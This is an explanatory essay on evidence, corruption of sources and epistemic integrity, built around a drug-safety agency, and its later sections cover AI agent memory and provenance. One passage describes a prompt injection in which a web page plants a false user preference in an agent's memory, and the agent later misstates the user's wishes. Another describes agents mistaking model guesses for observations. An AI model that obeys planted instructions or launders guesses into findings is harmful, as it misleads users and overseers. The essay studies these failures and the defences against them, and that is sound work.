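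The exaggeration is dangerous when the person is an assessor. Ten thousand reports might together imply that the drug injures only patients who also take a common antibiotic. A real assessor might never notice this, though an ideal one would know it as soon as the last report arrived. If nobody can read a finding or work it out, it is practically unavailable, even though it is in the database.

The model also leaves out persuasion. In it, an ideal reasoner who forgets nothing and knows that the drug injures the liver can never lose that knowledge, because new evidence can only rule out possibilities, not restore them. Real people often lose knowledge when a confident expert contradicts them or a clever forgery makes them doubt what they had good reason to believe. A proof that an ideal assessor would resist an attack is therefore little evidence that a tired human assessor would.

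Some logicians say an agent explicitly knows something only if a procedure available to the agent returns it as an answer. This definition is closer to what the agency needs, because the agency could use it to ask what its assessors can establish in the two days they have for each drug. In 2013, Pucella judged that logics for knowledge with limited resources were still too immature to provide a solid basis for this kind of work, even in cryptography, where the reasoner is a computer program with clearly defined limits.

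### Intact data and a false conclusion

Suppose 100,000 patients take an older drug, another 100,000 take a newer one, and each drug injures the livers of 50 of the patients who take it. Doctors normally report about one case in ten, so the agency receives five reports about the older drug. The older drug's manufacturer then pays for a campaign that urges doctors to watch for and report liver damage from the newer drug. Doctors now report four in five of those cases, so the agency receives 40 reports. The AI system correctly summarizes the database as containing eight times as many reports about the newer drug, and the assessors wrongly conclude that the newer drug is eight times as dangerous.

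Every report describes a real patient and comes from a real doctor. Nobody has altered a record, broken into the database or impersonated anyone, so an audit of data integrity and authentication would find nothing wrong. Yet the assessors' conclusion is false. The same 45 reports could arise because the newer drug is much more dangerous or because doctors merely report problems with it more often, and the assessors can't tell which from the database alone. They need information from elsewhere, such as complete hospital records for patients on both drugs.

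Data integrity can also fail without weakening a conclusion. If an employee secretly changes the postal code on one of the 40 reports, any conclusion that does not depend on postal codes is as well supported as before.

Neither data integrity nor protected knowledge implies the other. Data integrity requires the stored record to match the record that arrived, and a computer can compare the two within a single run. Protected knowledge of a claim requires evidence that rules out every situation in which the claim is false, and somebody has to consider what else could have produced that evidence.

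Information security still helps here, because change logs and signatures let the assessors rule out some explanations. The reporting campaign remains a possible explanation because it needed no unauthorized access.

### A country as an information system

In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), the political scientist Farrell and the security technologist Schneier argue that existing approaches to cybersecurity focus on either relations between states, such as deterrence, or the integrity of individual computer systems. They argue that neither approach explains attacks that manipulate people's expectations and shared understandings. They propose treating a whole polity as an information system with its own threat models and attack surfaces, meaning the places where an attacker can get at it.

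In *Information Attacks on Democracies*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) set out to explain why the same disinformation techniques seem to stabilize Russia and destabilize the United States. They start by distinguishing two kinds of political knowledge. Common political knowledge is what people in a society broadly agree on, such as how elections work and whether votes count. Contested political knowledge is what they disagree about, such as how high taxes should be.

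A democracy needs disagreement about policy and uncertainty about who will win the next election, because these push parties to compete with better ideas. But this competition works only if people agree on how the country chooses its leaders and which parties and groups exist. A stable autocracy needs almost the opposite. People must know who is in charge and will stay in charge, but be unsure which opposition groups exist, how much support they have and who might join forces.

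Autocracies and democracies are therefore each vulnerable where the other is strong. Before the Arab Spring, the Tunisian government required everyone to support it in public, so citizens who hated it could not tell how many others did too. Facebook let them find out and then organize. An attacker can damage a democracy by turning common knowledge into contested knowledge, for instance by persuading people that the vote count was rigged or by flooding public debate with so many fake voices that nobody knows who is real. Spreading many false stories about political groups can protect an autocrat but weaken an elected government.

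Farrell and Schneier recommend that democracies build public confidence in the institutions that hold the system together, make it harder for foreign and domestic groups to cooperate on disinformation (for example, by making political funding transparent), and take attacks by insiders as seriously as attacks by foreigners.

The framework also applies to the agency. People can dispute whether a particular drug is too dangerous, and the agency benefits from hearing doctors, manufacturers and patients argue about it. But it should be common knowledge how the agency reaches its decisions and that nobody can buy one. A manufacturer that disputes a warning with new trial data is taking part in the argument. If it spreads a false rumor that the assessors take bribes, it is attacking the common knowledge that the argument depends on, and the damage will extend to the agency's assessments of every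 other drug.

But Farrell and Schneier define common political knowledge as what people broadly agree on, whether or not it is true. A journalist who proves that an election was rigged also turns common knowledge into contested knowledge, so by this definition alone her work is hard to distinguish from an attack. Farrell and Schneier use their framework to predict what will make a regime unstable, and it does this well. To decide whether a disturbance is harmful, one also has to ask whether the shared belief was worth keeping, since the public should stop trusting the assessors if they really do take bribes.

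### Where the comparison breaks down

If a database is corrupted, its owner can restore a backup and check that the two match. There is usually no such record of what patients believed before a rumor spread, and because their beliefs were never identical, there is no master copy to compare them with. Under one NIST definition, computerized data is sound when it matches the source documents. For a belief about whether a drug injures the liver, the closest equivalent to a source document is the liver itself, which assessors can examine only through more reports, scans and trials.

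Restoring an old belief would often be a mistake, because a belief should change whenever the evidence does. Epistemic integrity concerns how well it does so. Data, by contrast, should stay the same until an authorized person changes it. No one in a free society has the authority to rewrite other people's beliefs, and an official with that power would be more dangerous than most of the attackers the official was meant to stop.

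The comparison also fails when the deceiver is allowed to speak. Restricting access to the database does not stop a doctor, manufacturer or patient from misleading the agency through the public form. Most research on security protocols has studied eavesdroppers, attackers who control the network, and insiders who control the network and hold a valid account. Pucella mentions a less common category, dishonest agents, who do not control the network and stay within the limits that apply to legitimate users. Many of the agency's likely adversaries would be dishonest agents.

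BAN Logic, which Burrows, Abadi and Needham devised for analyzing protocols, makes it easy to see how far cryptography can help. Suppose that the agency receives an encrypted report that the drug injured a patient's liver. It can reason as follows:

1. Only the agency and one hospital have the key, and the agency did not write the report, so the hospital did.
2. The report includes a random number that the agency has just issued, so the hospital wrote it recently. Assuming that the hospital sends only what it believes, the hospital believes the report.
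3. Assuming that the hospital has authority over the matter, the report is true.

Cryptography supports the claim that the hospital recently sent the report, but anyone using the logic has to assume that the hospital is honest and has authority on the matter. Assuming authority is reasonable for some claims, such as which diagnosis the hospital recorded. It is much less reasonable for the claim that the drug caused the injury, because the hospital may be sincere but mistaken.

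Shirey's glossary lists deception as a threat and defines it as anything that may lead an authorized entity to receive false data and believe it. That covers a doctor who invents a patient, but not the reporting campaign, in which every report was true. Shutting out suspicious sources would not solve the problem either. Network administrators can block strangers by default, but a drug-safety agency depends on them, because the first sign of a new danger may come from a patient it has never heard of.

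A defense can also change what people believe about the system it protects. In *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, Farrell and Schneier urge policymakers to consider how efforts to strengthen a system interact with public beliefs about it. If the agency deleted 3,000 forged reports and announced that it had done so, its database would be cleaner, but many people might conclude that the remaining reports were fake too and ignore the next warning.

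## Evidence that holds when a source may be corrupt

An agency that has deleted 3,000 forged reports may have missed some, so it still has to decide what it can conclude from the rest. Scientists face a milder version of this problem whenever an instrument might be faulty, and have to ask how much of a result would still hold if one of their assumptions were wrong.

### Strength and security

*Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) distinguishes the strength of evidence from the security of an evidence claim. Strength is how strongly the data indicate that a hypothesis is correct. Security is a property of the claim that the data are evidence for the hypothesis, and it depends on how easily the failure of an assumption would defeat that claim.

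Suppose a drug agency receives fifty reports, apparently from different doctors, of liver damage in patients who took a certain drug. The reports are strong evidence against the drug if they are independent of one another, but very weak evidence if one person wrote them all. Until the agency has checked, its claim to have strong evidence is insecure, however many reports there are. A study in which researchers examined thirty patients themselves might provide weaker evidence but support a more secure claim.

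Staley asks how strong the evidence for any such assumption is, and how much the main claim would be weakened if the assumption failed. The agency could strengthen the evidence by telephoning the doctors to confirm that fifty separate patients exist. Or it could make its claim less dependent on the assumption by obtaining hospital records from another country, which would still support a case against the drug if the reports turned out to be fake. Staley compares this choice to that of an engineer with material left over from a bridge, who can either reinforce the existing pilings or build extra ones. Backup evidence is worth having even when an assumption looks well supported, because the support may be weaker than it looks.

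But backup evidence doesn't protect every kind of claim. Suppose the agency combines the reports and the hospital records into one verdict, and the reports prove worthless. The agency was still right that it had some evidence, but its estimate of the strength of that evidence depended on both sources, so it could go wrong in more ways than an estimate based on one. The agency also can't use the agreement between the two sources to confirm both at once, because that would be circular.

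*Using Inferential Robustness to Establish the Security of an Evidence Claim* (Staley, 2011) gives a stricter definition. An evidence claim is secure for a person if it remains true in every scenario that the person's knowledge does not rule out. Hardly any claim about patient reports would meet this standard, and Staley presents robustness as a way to establish partial security. The definition resembles that of protected knowledge, but it applies to the claim about evidence rather than to the fact itself. An evidence claim can be secure even if the hypothesis it supports is false, because good evidence is sometimes misleading.

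### When agreement proves little

Agreement between sources is a good sign that they are right only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Staley imagines two particle detectors that give a signal at the same moment. If the second is so noisy that it goes off half the time when no particle is present, its signal is no reason to trust the first.

Agreement can also mislead when both detectors are good. Suppose they work on different principles but stand behind the same shielding, and some unsuspected radiation gets through. It sets off both detectors, so they agree for a reason unrelated to the particle.

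Shared errors of this kind can occur without deception. Habgood-Coote notes in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that until the 1980s, manufacturers set up photographic film and its processing to reproduce white skin accurately, and photographs systematically misrepresented people with darker skin. Hundreds of honest photographers could have compared their pictures and found no discrepancy.

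The fifty reports are much stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose the agency starts with a 10 percent probability that the drug injures the liver, and each report is 1.2 times as likely to arrive if the drug is harmful as if it is harmless. Fifty independent reports multiply the odds of harm by 1.2 fifty times, or by about 9,100 in total, which raises the probability to 99.9 percent. If all fifty come from one source, such as a law firm that filled in the forms for its clients, the odds may rise by a factor of only 1.2, which raises the probability to 12 percent. On the same assumption, five independent sources that send ten reports each raise it to 22 percent.

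The agency often won't know which of these situations it is in. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that somebody would send in a batch like this one, however large, even if the drug is harmless. The batch can then be at most 20 times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it is harmless, and the probability that the drug is harmful can't rise above 69 percent, even with five thousand more reports of the same kind. A few calls to the hospitals might raise it further, because they would help the agency find out whether one source was behind the batch.

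AI summaries raise the same problem. If the agency runs its system five times, or consults five systems from different companies, and is told each time that the drug is dangerous, all five answers may rest on the same forged journal article. In that case, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Even without a forgery, models trained on much of the same text may repeat its mistakes.

Staley's remedy, discriminant validation, is to check that the sources do not agree when the thing they are supposed to detect is absent. Physicists at Fermilab did this in 1994, when they announced the first evidence for the top quark. They used three algorithms to pick out particle collisions that had produced a bottom quark, which is a sign of a top quark. Their main algorithm picked out six collisions. In control data, at least one of the other two algorithms repeated the main one's mistakes only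 about 20 percent of the time, so if all six had been mistakes, the physicists would have expected about one to be picked out by a second algorithm, but five were. If each mistake had an independent 20 percent chance of being repeated, five or more would be repeated about once in 600 tries.

The agency could similarly ask its AI systems about a drug that doctors have long known to be safe for the liver. If the systems agree that it too is dangerous, their agreement about the suspect drug means little. But this test works less well against a forger than against radiation, which affects every measurement. A forger can falsify the evidence about one drug and leave the control drug alone, so the systems could pass the test and still be wrong about the suspect drug. The agency would learn more by running the systems again without the suspect journal, or without any reports from the public form,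 and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion.

### Beliefs that could easily have been false

Philosophers apply a related idea to beliefs. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) define a belief as safe if we could not easily have had a false belief on the question, or on a sufficiently similar one, using the same method. They include similar questions because of cases like that of someone who works out tips using faulty rules that happen to give the right answer for 20 percent of $9.98. She would get that sum right every time, but her belief is unsafe because the same rules would give her wrong answers for other bills.

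A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it by the same method had it been false. In Barn County, Henry's belief about the one real barn is true but unsafe, because he could easily have looked at a façade instead.

In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, Matthews (2023) adapts this case to deepfakes, which are realistic videos, recordings or images that somebody has made or altered using machine learning. Derek, a radiologist, examines a scan and correctly concludes that it shows no tumor. He doesn't know that a hacker has added fake tumors to the other scans in the batch. Matthews argues that Derek, like Henry, lacks knowledge, because he could easily have picked up a different scan and formed a false belief.

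Derek's case differs from Barn County because a façade looks like a real barn, while the altered scans don't look like his clean one. If the hacker only adds tumors, a scan that looks clean probably is clean. Derek's belief is unsafe only in the sense that the same method would have misled him about other patients, or about this one if the hacker had reached the scan. A real tumor in a batch full of fake ones would be a closer parallel. The direction of tampering matters to the agency too, because forged reports of harm mainly make its warnings less reliable, and suppressed reports mainly affect its reassurances.

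Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, describe a 2019 study in which researchers in Israel added fake tumors to CT scans. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the altered scans, and the fakes still fooled them most of the time after the researchers warned them.

Matthews also considers a batch with only one fake. According to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a person knows something only if her true belief owes a good deal to her own ability and could not easily have been false. Matthews argues that, on this theory, people would also lack knowledge from online videos more generally. That conclusion is hard to accept, and intuitions about Barn County are not firm enough to justify it. Matthews and Kidd cite surveys in which a substantial minority of people, including philosophers, said that Henry does know.

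How easily a belief could have been false also depends on the incentive to fake evidence for it, as well as on how many fakes are already around. A forged batch of reports about an obscure ointment is a remote possibility, but it could easily happen once a rival manufacturer stands to gain a billion dollars from a warning about the ointment.

A belief can therefore be safe without being secure in Staley's sense. Safety depends on what could easily have happened, whether or not anyone is aware of it, while security depends on what the person making the claim can rule out. If no forger has ever taken an interest in the agency, its beliefs may be safe even though it cannot show that they are.

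### How fakes reduce the information in a video

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, treats the problem as a matter of degree and argues that fakes reduce the amount of information videos carry to viewers. As Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*, Fallis compares fakes to harmless king snakes, which are colored much like venomous coral snakes. The more king snakes there are, the less a predator can learn from the coloring, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

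Fallis builds on an account of information by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A video R carries the information that an event S happened if R is more likely when S happened than when it did not. The amount of information, in bits, is:

log₂ [P(S given R) / P(S)]

Here P(S) is the probability of the event before anyone takes the video into account, and P(S given R) is the probability afterward.

Suppose a video seems to show an agency official taking a bribe. Out of 1,000 officials in her position, 100 have taken one, so before considering the video, the probability that she did is 0.10. Such videos appear for 90 percent of the officials who took a bribe, which gives 90 genuine videos. If fakes appear for 1 percent of the 900 innocent officials, there are also 9 fake videos. If fakes become easy to make and appear for 20 percent of innocent officials, there are 180.

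| | Fakes for 1% of the innocent | Fakes for 20% of the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine videos | 90 | 90 |
| False videos | 9 | 180 |
| Probability of a bribe, given a video | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Information carried | 3.18 bits | 1.74 bits |

Certainty would correspond to 3.32 bits, so in the first case the video nearly settles the matter. In the second, the official is probably innocent. The genuine videos are the same in both cases, so a forger can destroy much of their value as evidence without altering any of them.

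The loss in bits is also larger when the event seemed unlikely to begin with, which is often when people most want to see a video. If half of all officials took bribes, the same rise in fakes would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.82, a loss of only about 0.3 bits, compared with about 1.4 in the example.

More videos can make up for the loss if they are independent. With fakes at 20 percent, three independent videos of the bribe would bring the probability back to 0.91. But a forger who can make one video can usually make more, and three videos from the same forger are no better evidence than one.

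A fake counts toward the 20 percent only if it is relevant and good enough to convince the audience in question. Harris points out that most existing deepfakes are pornographic, and that these hardly affect what people can learn from a video of a politician's speech. It is hard to say exactly which fakes are relevant. They might be fakes of this official, of any official, or of anyone taking a bribe, and the figure will differ for each. On whether fakes convince people, the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people told deepfakes from real videos no better than chance, yet overestimated their ability.

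### Whether the loss is serious

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, agree with Fallis that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that the threat is serious. They too argue from animal signals, which stay mostly honest despite mimics, and they identify four mechanisms that could keep photographs and videos honest as well:

- **Common interest.** Nestlings and their parents both benefit if begging is a true sign of hunger. In the same way, people who share family photographs or advertise a house usually want the pictures to be accurate.
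- **Physical limits.** A funnel-web spider signals its weight by vibrating its web, and a light spider can't easily imitate a heavy one. An automatic camera similarly limits what its user can alter.
- **Cost.** Only a healthy peacock can afford a showy tail. Faking a photograph has usually taken more skill and time than taking one.
- **Punishment.** Rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and fails to call. Newspapers and scientific journals punish people who manipulate images.

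The argument that images are reliable because they are hard to fake has weakened. In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga could say that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skills and plenty of good footage of the target. Companies have since released tools that generate realistic video from a typed description. Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that the signal might lose its force if honest and dishonest images became equally easy to make. The other three mechanisms don't depend on fakes being hard to make, but one of them, common interest, is missing in the cases that worry the agency, where the sender gains from deceiving it.

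They also argue that trusting videos can be worthwhile even when most are fake. If most of the fakes show cats doing funny things, believing them does almost no harm, while ignoring a genuine video might do a lot. When the probability that a video is genuine is 0.33, acting on it is worthwhile if the benefit of acting on a true one is more than twice the harm of acting on a false one. The agency should therefore open an inquiry into the official, which would do little harm if the video is fake, but should not dismiss her. But this argument shows only that videos would remain useful, not that people would know what happened. It also relies on the average harm done by a fake, and an attacker who has chosen a target will send a more harmful one. Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that a single deepfake could do great harm, for example by swinging an election.

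Their last argument is that deepfakes are parasites that depend on people trusting video. Harmless snakes benefit from bright stripes only while predators fear such stripes, so mimics lose their advantage if they become too common. This limits a forger who wants people to keep believing videos, but not one who needs to deceive the agency only once, or propagandists who spread incompatible stories to make people hesitate to believe anything.

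Habgood-Coote argues that viewers have always depended on the people whose job is to make, edit and publish recordings properly. If those people's norms are sound and they mostly follow them, viewers can learn from what they publish. This is a reply to the philosopher Regina Rini, who had argued that a video lets viewers see for themselves, without trusting whoever made it, and so acts as a "backstop" that keeps other people honest. On her view, deepfakes would make videos more like testimony. Habgood-Coote sees deepfakes as one more way to break norms that people already break, for instance by showing a real video out of context.

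Fake photographs were a problem long before AI. After William Mumler went on trial over his "spirit photographs", which appeared to show ghosts beside living people, the *New York World* asked in 1869, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert faked scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune. He photographed actors, replaced their heads with those of real communards and pasted the figures onto street views. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Newspaper photographs became more trustworthy largely because journalists built a professional identity around facts, and "faker" became an insult.

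Habgood-Coote concludes that anyone who considers deepfakes catastrophic must also be skeptical about recordings in general, but that doesn't quite follow, because Fallis's measure depends on how often false recordings appear, and the rate could be far higher in future than it was in 1898. One could also accept part of the conclusion and say that newspaper readers in 1898 learned less from the pictures than they thought. But the history shows that the rate depends on norms as well as technology. If doctors can lose their licenses for inventing patients, for example, a signed report from a doctor is less likely to be false and so carries more information than an anonymous one. Norms have less effect on people who send in anonymous reports from abroad, because nobody can punish them.

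Rini's worry about the backstop also remains partly justified. People can use the possibility of fakes to dismiss genuine evidence, even when the professionals have followed every norm. In 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a rival's large rally were fake.

Harris is closer to Fallis and asks exactly when fakes undermine warrant. One answer is that they do when relevant and convincing fakes exist. Harris tests this with a genuine video, released just before an election, of a politician using a slur. No such fakes exist, but only because the politician's opponents canceled their plan to make one when the real video appeared. Viewers could very easily have believed a fake, which seems to matter to whether their belief in the real video is warranted.

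The mere ability to make convincing fakes is not enough to stop us learning from a source. People have long been able to doctor photographs, and speakers have always been able to lie, yet we still learn from both. Nor does it explain why a video of a politician using a slur is more open to doubt than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, since both are equally easy to fake.

Harris concludes that what matters is the propensity of fakes to exist in an environment. This view handles the cases better, because a fake was likely in the election example even though none existed, and few people would bother to fake a platitude. It also suggests that the 20 percent in Fallis's formula should be the chance that a convincing fake would appear if the event had not happened, and not simply the share found in some past collection of videos. To estimate that chance, the agency would have to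 ask who wants it to believe the story and what they can do, much as it would when drawing up a threat model. The estimate will be uncertain, but often better than an average over all videos.

### Finding out that a source was corrupt

Suppose an assessor correctly believes that the drug injures the liver, but then learns that a rival manufacturer forged all fifty reports on which she based that belief. Matthews and Kidd describe a similar case in which a hacker adds a fake tumor to the scan of a patient who really has cancer. Neither the assessor nor the radiologist who read the scan had knowledge, because their beliefs were true only by luck, like James's belief about the dog hidden near the robot.

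Clarke-Doane and Baras distinguish between rebutting evidence, which indicates that a belief is false, and undermining evidence, which removes its justification without indicating that it is false. News of a forgery is normally undermining evidence. The assessor should return to the 10 percent she started from, not drop to zero, and the radiologist should order another scan instead of telling the patient that he is healthy. The assessor will have given up a true belief, but she has no way to see that it is true and would have no grounds for keeping it.

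Not every forgery should have this effect. Clarke-Doane and Baras defend the thesis that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Other philosophers think a belief can also be undermined by learning that nothing explains why it would match the facts. The thesis gives sensible results in the agency example. If the rival would have sent the fifty reports whether or not the drug was harmful, the assessor's belief was insensitive and she should give it up. If the rival forged only five, and the assessor has confirmed the other forty-five by telephone, she would have believed the same thing without the fakes and has little reason to change her mind.

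Sometimes knowing who tampered with the reports is evidence about the drug. If the rival was twice as likely to forge reports when the drug was harmless as when it was harmful, because there were no real cases to publicize, the probability that the drug is harmful should fall to about 5 percent. If the manufacturer deleted reports of liver damage, that probability should probably rise, since companies have more reason to hide real problems than imaginary ones.

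An agency that abandoned its conclusion whenever it found a forgery would be easy to manipulate. A manufacturer whose drug injures the liver could send in a few dozen clumsy fake reports of liver damage, hoping the agency would discover them and throw out the genuine reports too. The best protection is a second body of evidence that the manufacturer could not have tampered with, such as hospital records, which the agency should obtain before it discovers any fakes. The agency also needs to know which reports each of its conclusions rests on, so that it can remove the forged ones and recalculate without starting again.

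## Epistemic integrity in people, institutions and AI agents

An agency that knows which reports support each of its conclusions can correct a conclusion when one of those reports turns out to be forged. This ability is part of epistemic integrity, which a knowledge state has when it stays coherent, properly supported by its grounds and open to correction.

### Three conditions

Coherence means beliefs fit together. An assessor lacks it if she believes a drug is safe for everyone and also believes it is dangerous for heavy drinkers. An institution can lack it even if every employee is consistent. For example, the office that writes drug labels may treat the drug as safe while the office that tracks safety signals treats the danger as established.

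A person can be coherent even if their beliefs can't all be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* mentions an author who believes each statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain some mistake. Similarly, an agency that is 99 percent certain of each of its 1,000 findings should expect about ten to be wrong. It would be less coherent if it claimed that all 1,000 were right.

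An agency's stated confidence should also match its evidence. Of all the claims it makes with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent should turn out to be true. An agency can be overconfident, by treating forty anonymous reports as proof, or underconfident, by still calling a danger "possible" years after good studies have confirmed it.

Openness to correction means that new evidence can change a belief. For a person, this depends mostly on temperament and attention. In an institution, someone must also have the authority to reopen a file.

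A knowledge state can meet all three conditions and still be false. If the agency is right to be 90 percent sure of each of ten warnings, it should expect about one to be wrong, however carefully it handled that one. Epistemic integrity also differs from honesty. A manufacturer's chief toxicologist might weigh all the evidence, correctly conclude that the drug injures the liver, and then tell the agency that it does not. Her knowledge state meets the conditions even though she lies about it. Data integrity, too, is compatible with a complete failure of epistemic integrity. For example, a file might have listed the drug as safe since 2015 because of a study that its authors withdrew in 2018. The file has data integrity because nobody has tampered with it, but someone should have updated it after the study was withdrawn.

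### What an AI agent has to keep track of

*Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that work on a task over many sessions. Such an agent consists of a model, which interprets information and makes decisions, and a harness, the surrounding software that stores the agent's memory, runs its tools and records its goals. An agent has what Shen calls Agent Epistemic Integrity if its "active state", meaning everything it is currently relying on, is coherent enough to act on and can still be inspected and corrected.

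The active state includes more than facts. For the drug-safety agency's system, it would cover:

- the reports and articles it has retrieved
- how uncertain it is about each of them
- which tools it has already used and with what effects, such as a letter it has sent to a hospital
- what it is committed to doing next, such as recommending a warning if two more cases arrive

Shen asks that people be able to inspect the agent's state, since they can hardly correct what they can't see. Shen also asks that the agent's actions reflect how uncertain it is, which is close to the requirement that support match confidence.

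An agent can produce correct outputs without having this property. Suppose it recommends keeping a warning in place because of a year-old note in its memory. The study behind the note has since been discredited, but a newer study, which the agent has never read, justifies the warning. The recommendation is right by luck, and a tester who graded only recommendations would miss the problem. Shen therefore proposes tests that run across interruptions. The tester changes some facts between sessions, then measures how many of the agent's working beliefs are out of date and checks whether it recognizes what it has already done and notices that a goal has expired.

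An agent can also get worse when neither part is faulty. If the agency replaces the model with a newer one, the stored notes stay the same, but the new model may give them more or less weight than the old one did. Shen calls this "interface volatility" and recommends a fixed contract between the two parts. The harness would supply each belief with its source, date, scope and confidence, and would mark any belief that has been replaced. The model would return its conclusions with their sources and uncertainty.

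Shen supports the contract with an example in which an agent resumes work and finds an instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. The approval may still be current, or somebody may have revoked it since the last session. An agent that sees only the instruction can't tell which, so it must act the same way in both cases, and Shen concludes that it must fail in at least one. That doesn't quite follow, because an agent that always rechecks the approval would be safe in both. But it would need somewhere to check, and rechecking everything would be slow, so the example still shows that the agent needs either the extra information or a way to get it.

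Shen's paper makes an argument and leaves testing it to later work. It assumes that facts become outdated, actions have lasting effects, goals can expire, and the model and harness change independently. These assumptions would all hold for the agency's system.

### How a guess gains authority

Suppose the system has produced the hypothesis that the drug is dangerous and calls a tool named "liver expert". The tool is only another language model, and it returns the answer that the risk is high. The harness files this answer among the tool results, next to the results of database searches. The system then treats it as observed evidence, although it is a guess and nobody has examined a patient. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this semantic laundering.

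On their account, a step adds warrant to a claim only if it brings in new observations or new rules of inference that somebody has validated. Laundering happens when a weakly supported claim passes through a tool or other interface and is then treated as well supported, without any such step. The claim may well be true, but the system has overestimated the support for it.

Romanchuk and Bondar divide tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database searches, report on the outside world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform observations in a fixed way. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, and a system should never file these as observations. Their main result, the "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing", has three assumptions:

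1. The system treats claims from the agent and claims from its tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool's result as an observation, whatever kind of tool it is.
3. Claims that language models generate can influence how firmly the system asserts other claims.

Romanchuk and Bondar sketch the proof. One model makes a claim, and a tool passes it to a second model, which comments on it. By the second assumption, the comment counts as an observation. By the third, the comment helps decide whether the system asserts the original claim. The status of a claim therefore depends on another claim that came from the same kind of process. They call this circular and conclude that better models cannot fix it. They ran no experiment, arguing that a result that follows from its premises doesn't need one.

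"Circular" seems too strong. A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion also supports one judgment with another, and the colleague's agreement can still be evidence. Suppose the agency starts with a 10 percent probability that the drug is harmful. It knows from past cases that the expert tool flags 80 percent of harmful drugs as dangerous, but also 10 percent of harmless ones. If the tool flags this drug, the probability rises to 47 percent. The result is evidence, although much weaker than an examination of injured patients. Romanchuk and Bondar rule it out by assuming that the quality of the process that generates a claim does not affect the claim's warrant, which a process reliabilist would deny. Their objection is stronger if the two models learned from much the same texts.

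They also overstate what observers can learn from a database query, which they describe as returning the actual state of the world. A search of the agency's database shows only that a report arrived, not that the patient exists.

### Recording what kind of support a claim has

Both objections suggest that a system should store each claim together with the kind of support it has. He and Yu (2026) designed such a scheme, called typed provenance, in *Stored Is Not Supported*. It is meant for agents that remember past sessions and make statements about themselves, their users and people connected with them. Such an agent might read a web page with a planted instruction claiming that its user prefers to disclose data publicly. It might then summarize this in the user's profile and, in a later session, tell the user that he asked for his information to be public.

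In the scheme, each stored claim has a role, a period of validity, a list of who may see it and links to everything it depends on. The roles fall into three groups:

| Group | Roles | Examples in the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report | A reading from a sensor, a hospital's signed report |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation, memory interpretation, recorded belief | A count of reports, a summary of them, the agency's official view |
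| Unverified | Model prior, unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis | Something the model absorbed in training, a web page, a guess about the cause |

A claim that depends on anything unverified can never count as an observed event or an attributed report, however often the system stores or rewords it. A hospital's authenticated message can establish that the hospital reported an injury, but it never counts as a direct observation of the injury. Two claims are independent only if they trace back to entirely different original sources. If somebody withdraws a source, every claim that depends on it loses its support unless the claim has another complete set of grounds that doesn't rely on that source. The system keeps the old record to show what the agent once relied on.

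Before the agent makes a statement of the relevant kind, a separate program checks it against these records. The program may find that the records support the statement, that they conflict or are out of date, or that they contain no qualifying support. In the last case it returns "unknown", which does not mean that the statement is false.

He and Yu test the program and prove that it releases only statements that obey the rules, provided that it finds every relevant claim in the agent's text, applies each rule correctly and sees every outgoing message. Finding every claim is hard because, as they acknowledge, ordinary prose can imply things without stating them.

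The test used 24 cases written by hand. In 19 of these, the agent had an opportunity to make an unsupported, outdated or otherwise improper statement. The program blocked 17 of them and reported in the other two that the records conflicted. It also allowed all five legitimate statements. A simpler rule based only on source labels let through 18 of the 19. The test is a good check that the program does what its designers intended, but it didn't involve a language model, so it is weak evidence about how a real agent would behave. The agency would also have to extend the scheme from statements about users to claims about drugs.

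### Two failures in the agency

In March, a hospital reports a patient whose liver failed with no apparent cause other than the drug. The agency's system reads the report and stores a note that the hospital has confirmed a case. In April, the hospital withdraws the report because its laboratory mixed up two blood samples. Staff mark the report as withdrawn, but nothing links the report to the system's note. In May, an assessor asks the system about the drug, and it retrieves the note and recommends a warning.

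Typed provenance would let the system trace the withdrawal to the note. But He and Yu's rule checks only whether a belief still has some support, so the system also has to recalculate its confidence. Suppose the agency started with a 10 percent probability of harm, and three cases like this one each multiplied the odds by five, raising the probability to 93 percent. Without the withdrawn case, it is 74 percent. The belief would still pass the check because the other two cases support it, but the agency should be much less confident and may want to wait before issuing a warning.

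The second failure starts with a reasonable guess. After reading ten reports, the system hypothesizes that the drug injures only patients who also take a common antibiotic, and it stores this as a finding. A month later, it retrieves the finding, looks more closely at new reports that mention the antibiotic, and writes a summary that supports the idea. The month after that, it has two internal documents that agree, and an assessor who reads both cannot tell that they came from the same guess.

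No outsider has interfered, and the guess may be right. Under typed provenance, it would remain a hypothesis, and the two documents would not count as independent. To establish it as a finding, the agency would need evidence beyond what the system used to form it. The agency could use another country's hospital records to compare liver injuries in patients who took the antibiotic and patients who did not.

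### Signed content records

Provenance matters for material from outside the agency too. C2PA, a technical standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets the maker of a photograph, video or document attach a signed history to it. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A camera or editing program writes a record of how the file came about, such as the device, the date or the use of an AI generator.
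2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string that would almost certainly be different if the content were different, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a particular company, organization or device.
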